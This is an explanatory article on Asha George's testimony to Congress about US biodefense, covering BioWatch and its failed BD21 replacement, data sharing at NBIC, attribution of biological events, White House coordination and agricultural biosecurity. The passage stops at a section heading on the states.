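# Asha George's Testimony to Congress on Biological Threats and Emerging Technology

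## Who is Asha George, and when has George testified to Congress?

Asha M. George is an American specialist in public health security who took charge of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former US officials, in 2014. Biodefense means everything a country does to prevent, detect, respond to, attribute and recover from biological events, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. George testified on the subject to House and Senate committees at least six times between June 2019 and September 2025. Most of that testimony is about how the government runs biodefense, such as who is in charge and whether the warning systems work, and a smaller part is about biotechnology and AI.

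### From Army intelligence to the Commission

According to the CV she filed with Congress in 2025, George earned a master's degree in public health in 1988, with a final paper on the US Army's role in infectious disease research. She then spent four years on active duty as a military intelligence officer and served in the Gulf War, first as a battalion intelligence officer and then as a platoon leader. In 1997 she earned a doctorate in public health from the University of Hawaii, with a dissertation on how well American aid organisations working overseas had prepared for threats to their own security.

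From 1999 to 2001, George ran emergency preparedness at the Association of Public Health Laboratories, where she coordinated technical work on the national network of laboratories that tests for bioterrorism agents. She then spent two years on biological programmes at NTI, a non-profit group that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. From 2007 to 2011 she was on the staff of the House Committee on Homeland Security, ending as staff director of its intelligence subcommittee. She led investigations into how the Department of Homeland Security was countering weapons of mass destruction, and she was the main author of a bipartisan bill on the subject in 2010. Two of her staff reports led to hearings of the full committee. She returned to the committee as a witness in October 2019.

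George has worked with the department she criticises most. After leaving the House, she worked until 2015 for a contractor that supplied it with analysis. In 2015 and 2016 she was a principal at a consultancy that also served it, so her first two years at the Commission overlapped with paid work on the department's behalf. She joined the Biden transition's review team for the department in 2020 and sat on one of its intelligence advisory groups from 2023 to 2025. This experience makes her criticism detailed, but it also means she played a small part in the system she describes. Nearly all her publications are on policy and preparedness, apart from one virology paper she co-authored in 2025, and her testimony is stronger evidence of how agencies behave than of what a laboratory can do.

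### What the Commission is

The Commission was founded in 2014 and was called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense until 2019. The Atlantic Council's *about the commission* describes it as "a privately funded entity" that assesses US biodefense and recommends changes. Unlike the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, it was not created by an act of Congress. It cannot compel agencies to hand over documents or answer questions, and its recommendations take effect only if Congress or the executive branch adopts them.

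The commission instead has access through its members, who are former politicians and senior officials. When George first testified, the co-chairs were Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security. Donna Shalala, a former Secretary of Health and Human Services, now shares the chair with Ridge. Tom Daschle, once the Senate majority leader, has been a member throughout the period of George's testimony. The Atlantic Council's *Anna Eshoo Joins Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* (2025) marked the arrival of a former congresswoman who had been the senior Democrat on the House's main health subcommittee. In February 2026 the Atlantic Council (2026) announced that Raj Panjabi, until then an ex officio member, would become a commissioner, bringing the number to ten. Some members return to government and later rejoin the commission, as Kenneth Wainstein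 did after running intelligence and analysis at the Department of Homeland Security from 2022 to 2025.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Promote the Antidote* (2026), a report on toxins, lists only three staff members, George as director and two associate directors.

Private donors fund the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. In 2019 the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, was its fiscal sponsor, which means it received and managed funds for a project that was not a legal entity itself. On 25 September 2025 the Commission announced that it would join the Atlantic Council, a think tank on international affairs, as an initiative of the Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025). It named one donor, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and mentioned unnamed "other donors". The announcement came nine days after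 George's sixth appearance before Congress, so she made all six while the Commission was still separate from the Council.

### The two Blueprints

Nearly everything George has asked Congress for goes back to *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*, which the Commission published in 2015. The Blueprint makes 33 recommendations, with 87 short-, medium- and long-term action items under them. Some action items call for legislation and others for a change of policy or programme. The first recommendation is to place biodefense in the office of the Vice President, and others deal with disease surveillance, attribution, hospitals, vaccines and treatments, and the rules on dangerous pathogens.

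George attached all 33 recommendations to her first written statement for the record and cited the same totals again in 2023. The second edition, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), appeared in April 2024 with 36 recommendations and 185 action items. The number of recommendations barely changed, but the number of action items more than doubled, which raised the average from fewer than three per recommendation to about five. The increase could reflect new threats or finer drafting as easily as neglected advice. Because the list changed, figures for how much of "the Blueprint" the government has carried out make sense only with the year attached.

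### Six appearances

George's CV gives the titles of the first five hearings, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Press Releases* record the sixth.

- **June 2019, House Committee on Oversight and Reform** (Subcommittee on National Security): "U.S. Biodefense, Preparedness, and Implications of Antimicrobial Resistance for National Security".
- **October 2019, House Committee on Homeland Security** (Subcommittee on Emergency Preparedness, Response, and Recovery): "Defending the Homeland from Bioterrorism: Are We Prepared?"
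- **2020, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs**: "Are We Prepared? Protecting the U.S. from Global Pandemics", a roundtable.
- **February 2022, the same Senate committee**: "Addressing the Gaps in America's Biosecurity Preparedness".
- **February 2023, House Committee on Energy and Commerce** (Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations): "Challenges and Opportunities to Investigating the Origins of Pandemics and Other Biological Events".
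- **September 2025, House Committee on Homeland Security**: a hearing of the Subcommittee on Emergency Management and Technology on the 16th of the month.

The subject of George's testimony shifted with events. Two hearings in 2019, before Covid-19 was known, dealt with preparedness, one of them with bioterrorism in particular. The 2020 roundtable turned to pandemics, and in 2023 the House asked how investigators might establish where an outbreak had come from. Four of the six appearances were before the two homeland security committees, which helps explain why George said so much about the Department of Homeland Security's programmes, including BioWatch, its network of outdoor air samplers.

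The June 2019 hearing differed somewhat from the others because it also covered antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. George treated resistance as something that makes every other biological event worse. For example, she said that hospitals try to discharge patients quickly so that they do not catch resistant infections on the ward, but that this would fail in a large outbreak because patients would have nowhere to go, especially if neighbouring areas were fighting the same disease. She asked the federal government to work through scenarios of attacks and pandemics involving drug-resistant disease and to base its plans on the results.

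### Whose views the testimony carries

In *Statement for the Record*, from the first of these hearings, George (2019) spoke "on behalf of our Panel" and named its six members. Her pronouns are a fair guide to whose position she is giving. She uses "we" for findings and recommendations, including when she stands by the proposal to put the Vice President in charge, and "I" almost only for courtesies and a closing appeal to remember the public's fears. A proposal that matches a numbered recommendation in one of the Blueprints can therefore safely be attributed to the Commission. Her spoken answers to questions from members of Congress need more care, since a witness has no time to clear them with a panel of former officials. Articles and interviews under George's name alone express her own views unless she attributes a view to the Commission.

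George's own work overlaps with the Commission's. Her CV lists 15 Commission reports, starting with the 2015 Blueprint, among her publications. When she cites a Commission report to support a claim, it is therefore not an independent source. Independent support has to come from elsewhere, such as government auditors or the State Department.

In a 2026 video interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, George argued that falling vaccination would weaken the population to the point where a stronger nation could "push us around and take over". Al Mauroni, who writes a newsletter on weapons of mass destruction, published a scathing reply, *The Continued Death of Bioexpertise* (Mauroni, 2026). He supports a strong national vaccine programme but could not see what invasion scenario George had in mind, and he denied that she should count as an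 authority on biological weapons. His criticism of the invasion claim is persuasive, at least as she put it in the interview. However, the remark was not testimony, and the Commission's recommendations do not depend on it.

### George's position in late 2026

Mauroni's post, dated 23 November 2026, also calls George the "former executive director" of the Commission and mentions her "former connections with think tanks", which probably means she has left. The first phrase could instead refer to her old title, since she was executive director until the move to the Atlantic Council and director afterwards.

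If so, she left recently. HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*, which reported a decision the Commission made in the summer of 2026, quoted her as director, and the Atlantic Council's staff profile, *Asha M. George*, still gave her that title in August. Mauroni gives no date, reason or successor, and a hostile blog post is weak evidence that the leadership changed. George appears to have led the Commission from 2014 until at least August 2026 and had probably left by late November. It is unclear who leads it now. Her seat on the *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board is better documented. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Welcoming new board members* announced it in October 2019, and Mauroni describes it as current.

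### The threat as George describes it

George sorts biological events by cause. Some occur naturally, like pandemic influenza or Zika; some begin with an accident, typically in a laboratory; and others are deliberate attacks by terrorists or by a state at war. In her June 2019 account, any of these becomes a matter of national security when it is large enough to disrupt the functioning of society. She therefore asks for one system to deal with all three. Hospitals must treat the sick in every case, and in the first days nobody may know which kind of event they are facing.

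In her written statement of February 2023, George (2023) illustrated the threat of natural outbreaks by quoting Ron Klain, who had coordinated the White House response to Ebola. Klain told a Commission meeting in May 2017 that the President's advisers would probably have to report "a catastrophe of historic proportions" at some point during that presidency. He had in mind an outbreak that would cause mass deaths in a remote part of the world and might then reach the United States, and Covid-19 arrived before the presidential term ended.

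George gave less evidence for her account of deliberate threats. In June 2019 she told a House subcommittee that the danger had "only increased" since 2001. She said that the panel suspected North Korea and other countries of continuing or creating weapons programmes, and that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had been open about wanting such weapons, but she gave no evidence that any of them had the capability. She conceded that US intelligence had missed the Soviet Union's continuing weapons work after the United States ended its own. She also listed Russia among the governments that shared the panel's worries, which seems odd in view of what came later.

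Since 2021, the State Department has assessed in its yearly reports on compliance with arms control agreements that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, in breach of the international treaty that bans them. It has been more guarded about China and Iran, raising concerns about research that could have military uses. George's later testimony draws on these findings, which are stronger support than the panel's suspicions were. However, the department publishes little of the underlying intelligence, so outside readers have to take its judgement largely on trust.

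The only deliberate attack George describes at length is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The letters shut the Hart Senate Office Building for three months. One of them targeted Daschle, who later became a commissioner. George thinks the episode showed that the country was "not adequately prepared", and the costly clean-up supports her view. The case also suggests that the next attacker might be an insider rather than a foreign state or a terrorist group, because the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at one of the Army's own biodefense laboratories.

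George told the House in June 2019 that it was too late to get ahead of the threat itself, "but we can get ahead of its impact". Doing so depends first on noticing an event soon after it begins.

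## Why does George say the country would detect a biological attack too late?

George blames two systems at the Department of Homeland Security. Its BioWatch air samplers look for too few agents and take too long to raise an alarm. The National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC), whose job is to turn other agencies' data into early warning, gets too little of that data. She raised these problems in nearly the same words in 2019, 2022 and 2025 because the systems had hardly changed.

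### How BioWatch works and where it loses time

The George W. Bush administration deployed BioWatch in 2003, using technology from the Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories. *Homeland Security Biowatch Program*, an entry in the White House budget office's list of federal programmes, describes it as "federally managed, locally operated". BioWatch is meant to detect an airborne attack before people fall ill. Someone who inhales anthrax, for example, usually feels well for days, and antibiotics work much better if treatment starts in that time.

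The samplers stand in outdoor public spaces in about 35 metropolitan areas and draw air through a filter. Someone has to collect the filter by hand at least once every 24 hours and take it to a public health laboratory. Staff there test it for five biological agents using the polymerase chain reaction, which copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect. If the test is positive, federal, state and local officials then have to decide whether an attack has happened and what to do.

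In October 2019, George told a House subcommittee that it could take up to 36 hours to notify anyone that a pathogen might be present. Up to 24 of those hours can pass before anyone collects the filter, so faster laboratory work alone would not eliminate the delay.

The last step has no fixed length because officials must interpret an ambiguous result. The process inactivates the sample, so nobody can tell whether the organisms were alive when they reached the filter, and George said the system could not distinguish harmful pathogens from the normal background. She added that federal agencies often disagree about what to do next and do not always consult the local health leaders who would have to act.

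George's main claim is that hospital admissions would reveal an attack "long before the system definitively reported a positive test result". She told the Senate this in 2022 and repeated it to the House in 2025, adding that the equipment "barely functions". If BioWatch's first notification does arrive within 36 hours, it should come before most anthrax patients reach a hospital. Her claim therefore holds only if a definitive result comes long after the first notification, or if the samplers miss the release altogether. Both are plausible, but in her statements she gives no timings for confirmation and cites no exercise that compared BioWatch with hospitals.

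Her complaint about the short list of agents is easier to verify. George pointed out in 2022 that BioWatch could not help track Covid-19 because it was built to find a handful of agents that countries had previously turned into weapons. The department was spending about $80 million a year on the system in 2019 and more than $80 million in 2025.

### The failure of BD21

The department has tried at least twice to replace this technology. Defense Daily's *Despite Canceling Next-Generation Bio-Detection System, DHS Examining Upgrades, Advances To BioWatch* reported that the department had canceled an earlier project to automate sample collection and analysis. In 2018 the department started again with Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21.

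George criticised BD21 within a year, saying in her October 2019 statement that the department had set no requirements for the new equipment and was testing old Defense Department technology when more advanced candidates were available. She said it had also left state and local partners "almost entirely out of the loop", although their staff would have to run the system. HSToday's *CWMD Has 'Spun Down Worse and Worse' with 'Flawed' Biothreat Detection* reported that she warned at that hearing that the work was "going in the wrong direction".

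By 2022 she had a more technical objection to BD21. It relied on an anomaly detection algorithm, which flags changes from normal air instead of identifying a particular organism. That could save a great deal of time, but nobody had proved that the algorithm worked. BD21 would also have started with only indoor detectors, leaving the old outdoor samplers in place.

The department paused BD21 in October 2021 after recognising the limits of anomaly detection. It had paused the programme before for other reasons. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* described what may be one of those earlier pauses, which the under secretary for management ordered pending an assessment of capabilities. The department ended BD21 in 2024. George told the House in September 2025 that it was "no closer to a more capable national biological detection system" than when she had testified six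 years earlier.

Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, puts more of the blame on Congress. He was replying to a November 2026 *New York Times* article that said officials had never significantly updated BioWatch and had cancelled attempts to modernise it for lack of money. He thinks the department failed to persuade Congress to pay for better detectors and that Congress deliberately held it back. He also recalls that a contractor once offered an improved version, but it cost more and the department could not test it properly. That inability supports George's 2019 complaint about how the department tested equipment. A lack of money may explain why BioWatch was never significantly updated, but not why BD21 began without requirements.

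### Why NBIC has too little data

Besides air samplers, the plan relied on NBIC to combine reports on human, animal and plant disease from across the government so that analysts could spot patterns no single agency could see. George says NBIC is weak because Congress gave it this job without requiring other departments to share their data.

In 2022 she said that NBIC "works endlessly to convince others to provide data". A few agencies sent a little data, but the centre relied on public sources for many of its products. In 2025 she gave the example of the Department of Agriculture, which receives data from states and the agricultural industry but does not share it with Homeland Security. Some infections pass from animals to people, so an unusual cluster of infections on farms could be the earliest sign of a biological event, and NBIC might learn of it from the news.

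Christopher Currie of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had independently reached much the same view. He told the Senate in 2022 that NBIC summarised public information fairly well, but that federal and state officials learned little new from it. He also said that Homeland Security, Defense, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services had four separate surveillance efforts, none of which worked together.

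A law that forced agencies to share data would help, though probably less than it first appears. George told senators that NBIC lacked the capacity to analyse large amounts of data, so Congress would also have to pay for that capacity. Farms might also report less if they expected their data to be shared more widely, because news of a sick herd can cost them sales. George does not address this risk in her testimony.

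### Did better detectors already exist?

The most useful test of George's case was a February 2022 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, transcribed in *Addressing the Gaps in America's Biosecurity Preparedness* (2023). Senator Rob Portman asked the three witnesses whether the country had adequate surveillance for biological attacks. All three said no, but they disagreed about how to fix the problem.

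George said that her first priority was to shut down BioWatch and BD21 and replace them with working technology that other agencies already had. Her evidence was strongest for the Defense Department, which had installed indoor detectors and collected data on their performance. NASA had technology, paid for by Homeland Security, that could be adapted for the purpose. She only inferred that the national laboratories could build something better now, since they had built the original BioWatch more than 18 years earlier. Under questioning, she conceded that neither the Defense Department nor NASA claimed to have a complete solution.

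Currie was concerned about how such tools would work outside the laboratory or the battlefield. He said that BD21 faced technical limits, and that nobody knew how well its parts would work together in train stations or at sporting events. False alarms were still a serious problem. "That does not work, if you have to evacuate a subway station," he said.

Fast detection is hard because the more often a system takes readings, the more accurate each one has to be. If 500 detectors each gave a false alarm once in every million readings, the network would produce a false alarm about every five and a half years with daily readings, but more than four a year with hourly readings. Real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, and local officials would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

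Currie made the stronger case on the evidence available. George showed that better detectors existed, but not that they would work in a crowded American station. BD21's failure does not settle whether they would, since one of her complaints was that it tested outdated equipment. Congress would learn far more from a trial of the Defense Department's newer detectors in a working station, with published false alarm rates, than it could from either witness.

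Gerald Parker, a former commander of the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, objected to switching BioWatch off before replacing it. He called the top three bioterrorism threats "anthrax, anthrax, and anthrax" and said he would not want to be the official who turned the system off three months before an attack. He preferred to keep the current detectors in the places that most needed them while research continued. In practice, George's position was close to his. She accepted in her written statement that Congress would not end BioWatch without a replacement, and the Commission's *Saving Sisyphus* (2021) offered a plan for deploying better technology in stages.

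The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, agreed that the programmes had not measurably improved the country's ability to identify threats, but he credited them with better coordination between federal and local partners. His point is reasonable, since BioWatch gives local laboratories and federal officials cause to work together every day. However, the department's inspector general found in 2021 that BioWatch no longer held routine large-scale exercises in the areas where it operated, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program*. Officials learn who will do what in a crisis through such exercises, so the benefit Peters described was probably shrinking.

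The inspector general also criticised BioWatch's limited coverage and the narrow range of threats it could detect. GAO's review of BD21 the same year found the technical problems that Currie described. Both audits came before the hearing. The clearest evidence since then is the department's decision to abandon BD21 two years after the hearing.

### What George asked for instead

In its 2015 Blueprint, the Commission had asked for incentives to develop rapid diagnostic tests that doctors could use at the bedside (recommendation 30) and a modern replacement for BioWatch (recommendation 31). George later asked for much more than air sampling. She told senators in 2022 that a good system would use many kinds of detector, indoors and outdoors, and combine their readings with signs such as unexplained hospital cases or a rush on certain medicines at pharmacies.

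Most of the detailed proposals come from the Commission's *The Athena Agenda* (2022), which George presented to the House in February 2023. The most important is pathogen-agnostic sequencing. A BioWatch test can find only the agents on its list, whereas this method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could detect an organism that nobody was looking for. Its weakness is that ordinary samples of air or wastewater are full of harmless microbes, many of them unfamiliar, and analysts have to decide which organisms matter.

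| Proposal | What George wanted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing for any pathogen | A federal plan to expand capacity, including more samples from hospitals and wastewater | Plan within one year, sequencing everywhere within five |
| Portable sequencers | A list of who needs them, then research to make them affordable outside laboratories | 180 days for the list, one year for the research plan |
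| Multiplexed detection | Tests that look for a very large number of pathogens at once | In use within five years |
| National public health data system | One system for federal, state, local and private data, with personal details removed | Running within three years |

The case for the data system is the strongest of the four because of Covid-19. Parker told the Senate that federal officials took about six months to get the hospital data they needed to track the disease locally. The agencies built the data connections during the emergency, and both he and Currie wanted the government to keep them.

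In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), the Commission proposed spending $10 billion a year for ten years on research and development. That is about 125 times BioWatch's annual budget and more than the $8.4 billion the Department of Health and Human Services spent on all its biodefense work in fiscal 2022. George said the programme could "effectively take pandemic threats off the table within the next decade". This is her least convincing claim about detection. Better technology could shorten the time to a warning and to a vaccine, but much of the damage from Covid-19 came from slow decisions and poor coordination, as her own testimony shows.

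Congress has adopted some of the Commission's ideas, but little of this programme. When George listed the successes in 2025, she named the national biodefense strategy, a yearly review of biodefense spending and several measures on animal disease. The closest thing to new money for detection was a 2025 law that directed $233 million to animal health programmes that include a network of diagnostic laboratories. Her list included no BioWatch replacement, no national sequencing plan and nothing on the scale of Apollo. She still called biodefense "woefully" underfunded.

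### Where BioWatch stands in late 2026

BioWatch still receives federal funding. DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) offered local partners $10 million through about 20 agreements, with applications closing in May. It is less clear who runs it. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reported that the office that ran BioWatch no longer exists and that DHS has spread its work among other units.

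The department is also looking for new methods. Its science officials said in September that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink detection (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). The same month they opened a competition for AI tools that can identify biological threats (Camden, 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). The tools have to find known, new and unknown threats in genetic data from environmental samples. In November eight entrants won up to $10,000 each and went on to the second stage (Newsroom America, 2026, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*).

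This is close to what George asked for. The competition covers any pathogen instead of a fixed list, and the department's Science and Technology Directorate is running it, as she had long said it should. But the total prize is nearly $1 million, little more than one per cent of BioWatch's annual cost. Like BD21, the approach depends on an unproven algorithm. The algorithm would also need samples, and the department has not yet shown how it would collect and sequence them quickly in dozens of cities.

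### Would the country see a pandemic coming?

In her 2026 video for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, George applied the same argument to pandemics. Asked how prepared the country would be for another Covid-19, she answered, "We wouldn't be tracking it." She said Americans would not know what was happening until the disease arrived. She blamed cuts to federal public health work, which came while Washington was also pushing states to prepare to respond without its help.

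Mauroni accepted that the cuts were significant but did not see how they would leave the country unable to detect an attack. Even with a weaker federal government, he argued, epidemiologists in state health agencies would notice a new disease affecting many people. He also thought George had confused the cuts to health programmes with the shift of disaster response to the states.

George and Mauroni are partly talking about different moments, George about the period before a disease reaches the United States and Mauroni about its spread once it is there. State epidemiologists would very likely notice a large outbreak, but by then it would be too late to slow the disease's arrival. State health agencies had not noticed Covid-19 before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention confirmed the first American case on 21 January 2020, though Portman told the 2022 hearing that later studies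 suggested the virus had been in the country for a couple of months by then.

That history supports George's worry about late warning, but it weakens her explanation, because the delay happened before the recent cuts. Her claim that nobody would be tracking a pandemic is also too strong. Foreign governments, researchers and journalists would still report a major outbreak abroad, and American officials could read those reports. They would more likely learn of it late and with poor data, as they did in 2020.

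## What does George say is wrong with attribution and federal coordination?

George says that when a biological event begins, nobody in the federal government is responsible for pulling together the evidence about where it came from. She sees this as part of a wider weakness, in which about 25 departments and agencies have biodefense duties but none can direct the others. Since 2015 Congress has adopted several of the Commission's remedies, but it has been more willing to order plans and reports than to give anyone authority over the departments.

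### Why attribution needs an owner

In February 2023, George told a House subcommittee that attribution means identifying the agent behind an event, its origin and, after an attack or accidental release, who might have made or spread it. Her definition covers natural outbreaks as well as crimes.

Identifying who carried out a biological attack could help a President decide whether to impose sanctions, break off diplomatic relations or go to war. George pointed out that American strategy for deterring such attacks includes a possible nuclear response. She thought these decisions were too important to leave to "a loose set of occasional federal players and policies".

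The investigators also have different aims. Police need evidence that will stand up in court, so they restrict who handles it. Public health officials need to share what they know fast enough to stop a disease spreading, and intelligence agencies have sources to protect. George told the subcommittee that these groups follow different rules on sharing information and that classification makes sharing harder. Agriculture and wildlife agencies sometimes join in. The State, Defense and Justice departments all have attribution duties, but no office directs the work or turns the results into something the White House can use.

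The record of her September 2025 hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism* (2026), contains two examples. George said the most worrying attack on farming would use a disease already present in the United States, because investigators would lose time working out whether it was an attack. Marty Vanier, who directs the National Agricultural Biosecurity Center at Kansas State University, said that border officers destroy the plants and animal products they seize without testing them. The government therefore loses evidence about what is coming in and from where.

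### The bioforensics centre

The National Bioforensic Analysis Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, does the laboratory work for investigations into suspected biological attacks. The Department of Homeland Security houses and funds it, but the FBI is its only user. Other agencies work with the FBI on their investigations and let it keep control of their samples.

George told the Senate in 2022 that the department's money in effect adds to the FBI's budget, which Congress does not allow. She said the arrangement had concerned the Commission for six years. FBI control makes some sense in a criminal case, where a court will ask who handled each sample. It works less well for a natural outbreak or a foreign attack, because health officials or the White House may need the results long before any trial.

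### The remedy, and what it leaves unsettled

The Commission's 2015 Blueprint called for better support for attribution. In 2021 the Commission recommended that the Secretaries of State, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly build a national attribution apparatus, a permanent arrangement for investigating and reporting to decision-makers. Nobody had built it by 2023, so George asked Congress to require an interagency working group to design it. The group would define each agency's role and set milestones for judging the evidence after any event with consequences for national security.

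The largest gap in the proposal is that George did not say who would decide if the FBI and the intelligence agencies disagreed. A working group whose members have equal authority might repeat the dispute it was meant to settle.

The Commission has taken no position on where the virus that causes Covid-19 came from. In *The State of U.S. Biodefense*, a May 2025 address to the commissioners, George (2025) explained that the intelligence agencies remained divided and that the Commission lacked some of the classified and unclassified information it needed to take one. A better organised government could compare its agencies' evidence sooner, but it still could not obtain records or samples that a foreign government withheld.

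Little seems to have happened since. George told the House in September 2025 that the country still had no national attribution apparatus, and Representative Ryan Mackenzie agreed that Congress needed to do more. The main biosecurity measures that federal agencies announced in September 2026 concern detection and medicines.

### Who should be in charge?

George told the House in June 2019 that one department cannot tell the others what to do or make them hand over information. The White House ran into this underlying problem in 2018, when it assigned the Department of Health and Human Services to plan how to carry out the new National Biodefense Strategy. The department had to collect details of every agency's biodefense work and what it cost.

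At the time, she proposed putting the Vice President in charge because the job needed someone at the White House with enough political and budgetary authority to set priorities and hold departments to them. She said even the national security adviser, who supported the strategy, had limited power to direct the rest of the government.

By 2022 the Commission had changed its proposal. George acknowledged that successive Presidents had chosen not to give the Vice President this responsibility. The Commission now wanted a deputy national security adviser for biodefense, overseen by the Vice President and supported by two teams of National Security Council staff, one for global matters and one for domestic matters.

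The newer version is easier for a President to accept, but weaker. If the national security adviser could not make departments act, a deputy would probably find it harder. The Vice President's oversight is supposed to compensate, but that works only if the Vice President takes an interest and the President wants that, and the original plan failed on this point. A full-time deputy could still help a good deal by noticing conflicts early and taking them to people with the power to settle them.

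In May 2025, George returned to a more modest request, urging the White House to set up a biodefense coordinating council, an idea from the 2015 Blueprint. She hoped that Gerald Parker, who worked there by then, would manage it.

### The record on the Blueprint

In 2022 George told senators how much of the Commission's 2015 Blueprint the government had carried out. It had completed 3 of the 87 action items and taken little or no action on 22. It had made some progress on the other 62, so the number of completed items alone understates what agencies had done. The Commission made this assessment itself, against a list it had written.

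The main recommendations on leadership and coordination fared as follows.

| What the Commission recommended in 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Put the Vice President in charge | Presidents had chosen not to by 2022 |
| A coordination council at the White House | George was still asking for one in May 2025 |
| A national biodefense strategy | The Trump administration issued one in 2018 and the Biden administration updated it in 2022 |
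| A unified biodefense budget | Congress required a yearly review of spending, and the first appeared in January 2023 |
| Better management of biological intelligence | Congress named a biodefense lead in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in its fiscal 2022 spending law |
| Better support for decisions on attribution | No national apparatus by September 2025 |

Congress and the White House have mostly adopted the recommendations that do not change each department's powers. Both parties have supported the strategy. President Obama signed the law that required it, and two later administrations wrote and revised it. Yet George told Congress in 2022, 2023 and 2025 that she was still waiting for the government to carry it out in full. The spending review shows what each agency spent, which was hard to see before, but it does not let anyone move money to where it would do more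 good.

The intelligence reform went further because Congress made a specific official, the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, the lead. Congress also added biosecurity to the center's name. George welcomed the reform in 2023 as "decisive action", but two years later she called the country's grasp of biological intelligence "weak at best".

Congress acted sooner on the 2024 Blueprint. George told the House in September 2025 that Congress had already included two of its ideas in the defense authorisation law for fiscal 2025. The law requires reviews of the Defense Department's biodefense posture in 2026 and 2029, and it gives the assistant secretary who handles nuclear, chemical and biological defense a role in both policy and purchasing.

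George wants Congress to order other departments to share data with NBIC. In a written answer after the September 2025 hearing, she doubted that Congress would make the effort, because the legislation would have to go to so many committees.

### The end of CWMD

The Department of Homeland Security tried to solve the problem internally in 2017 by merging several programmes into its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which officials wanted to be a hub for the whole department. Detecting a pathogen in a city is a different job from detecting radiation at a port, but George said in 2022 that Congress had modelled the office's legal powers on those of an older nuclear detection office and had said little about biological or chemical threats.

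She called the office "little more than the sum of its parts". It continued the programmes it had inherited, including BioWatch and NBIC, and gave the department's operating agencies, such as Customs and Border Protection, little beyond advice. Lines of responsibility were also confused, because by law the chief medical officer oversaw both programmes, but the office's assistant secretary ran them.

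President Trump's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed closing the office and spreading its work around the department. George told the House that this was "of little surprise" to the Commission and would not meaningfully weaken the department's ability to counter weapons of mass destruction. But she said the department had to keep that mission, the money had to stay with it, and Congress should require a yearly report on the department's biodefense policies, programmes and spending. She had asked for the same report in 2022, saying it would be easy to produce because the department should already be gathering much of the information for the government-wide spending review.

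Congress agreed to the closure in the fiscal 2026 spending law. Legis1, summarising an analysis by Congress's research service, described it as the one major concession the administration won from lawmakers, who had rejected many of its other proposals for the department. Coyle reported in May 2026 that a civil service coordinator would replace the assistant secretary. Coyle thought it sensible to give Customs and Border Protection the radiation scanners and move training to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, but expected the work to lose influence without a senior official to speak for it. Coyle also wanted Congress to rewrite the underlying law and hold oversight hearings.

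George's worry about the money had some basis even before the closure. OpenOMB's *Research and Development*, a published federal budget record, contains a notice that the department intended to transfer about $3 million of the office's fiscal 2025 biodetection money to Coast Guard operations, and another OpenOMB record contains a similar notice for about $2.1 million. The department said the office would not need the money until fiscal 2026. The sums are small, but George told Congress to prevent this kind of transfer.

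Congress had also given the department less direction than usual that year. *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (Painter, 2026) explains that Congress funded the department for fiscal 2025 by extending earlier terms, and that such a law comes without the usual report on how to divide money between programmes. A yearly biodefense report would make transfers like these easier to spot. It is unclear whether Congress attached one to the closure.

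### Food and agriculture

At the September 2025 hearing, George showed how unevenly the government pays for biodefense. According to the first biodefense spending review, the Department of Agriculture spent $700 million in fiscal 2022, while Health and Human Services spent $8.4 billion, 12 times as much. Fiscal 2025 appropriations gave $6.5 million to the National Veterinary Stockpile, which holds emergency animal vaccines and equipment, and $980 million, about 150 times as much, to the Strategic National Stockpile, its counterpart for people.

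A government may reasonably spend far more on protecting people than on protecting livestock, so these ratios do not prove that the animal programmes are underfunded. That depends on how much damage extra money would prevent. George cited estimates that African swine fever could cost the American pork industry $15 billion in the two years after it arrived and perhaps $50 billion in the long run, but she did not estimate how much a larger stockpile would reduce the loss. The extra $233 million that Congress provided for animal health in 2025 has to last until fiscal 2030.

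Her account of bird flu in dairy cattle is better evidence, though it shows a failure to coordinate more than a shortage of money. In written answers to the House Committee on Homeland Security, George said that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention usually leaves an animal disease to the Department of Agriculture until a person is exposed. The department usually leaves it to the states and farmers. The department did not require national milk testing until December 2024, nine months after the first cases in dairy cattle. Colorado and Michigan looked harder for cases and found many early, while states that did less put their neighbours at risk.

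The department could have paid for an earlier response by borrowing from the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body that finances farm programmes. Part of the problem was that farmers had little reason to report symptoms. The government compensates poultry producers for infected flocks, which has worked well, but George noted that such schemes depend on the animals being likely to die or suffer lasting harm. Aid for dairy farmers came late. She suggested making existing farm assistance conditional on reporting symptoms, which would cost little and need no new agency.

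### Can the states take over?

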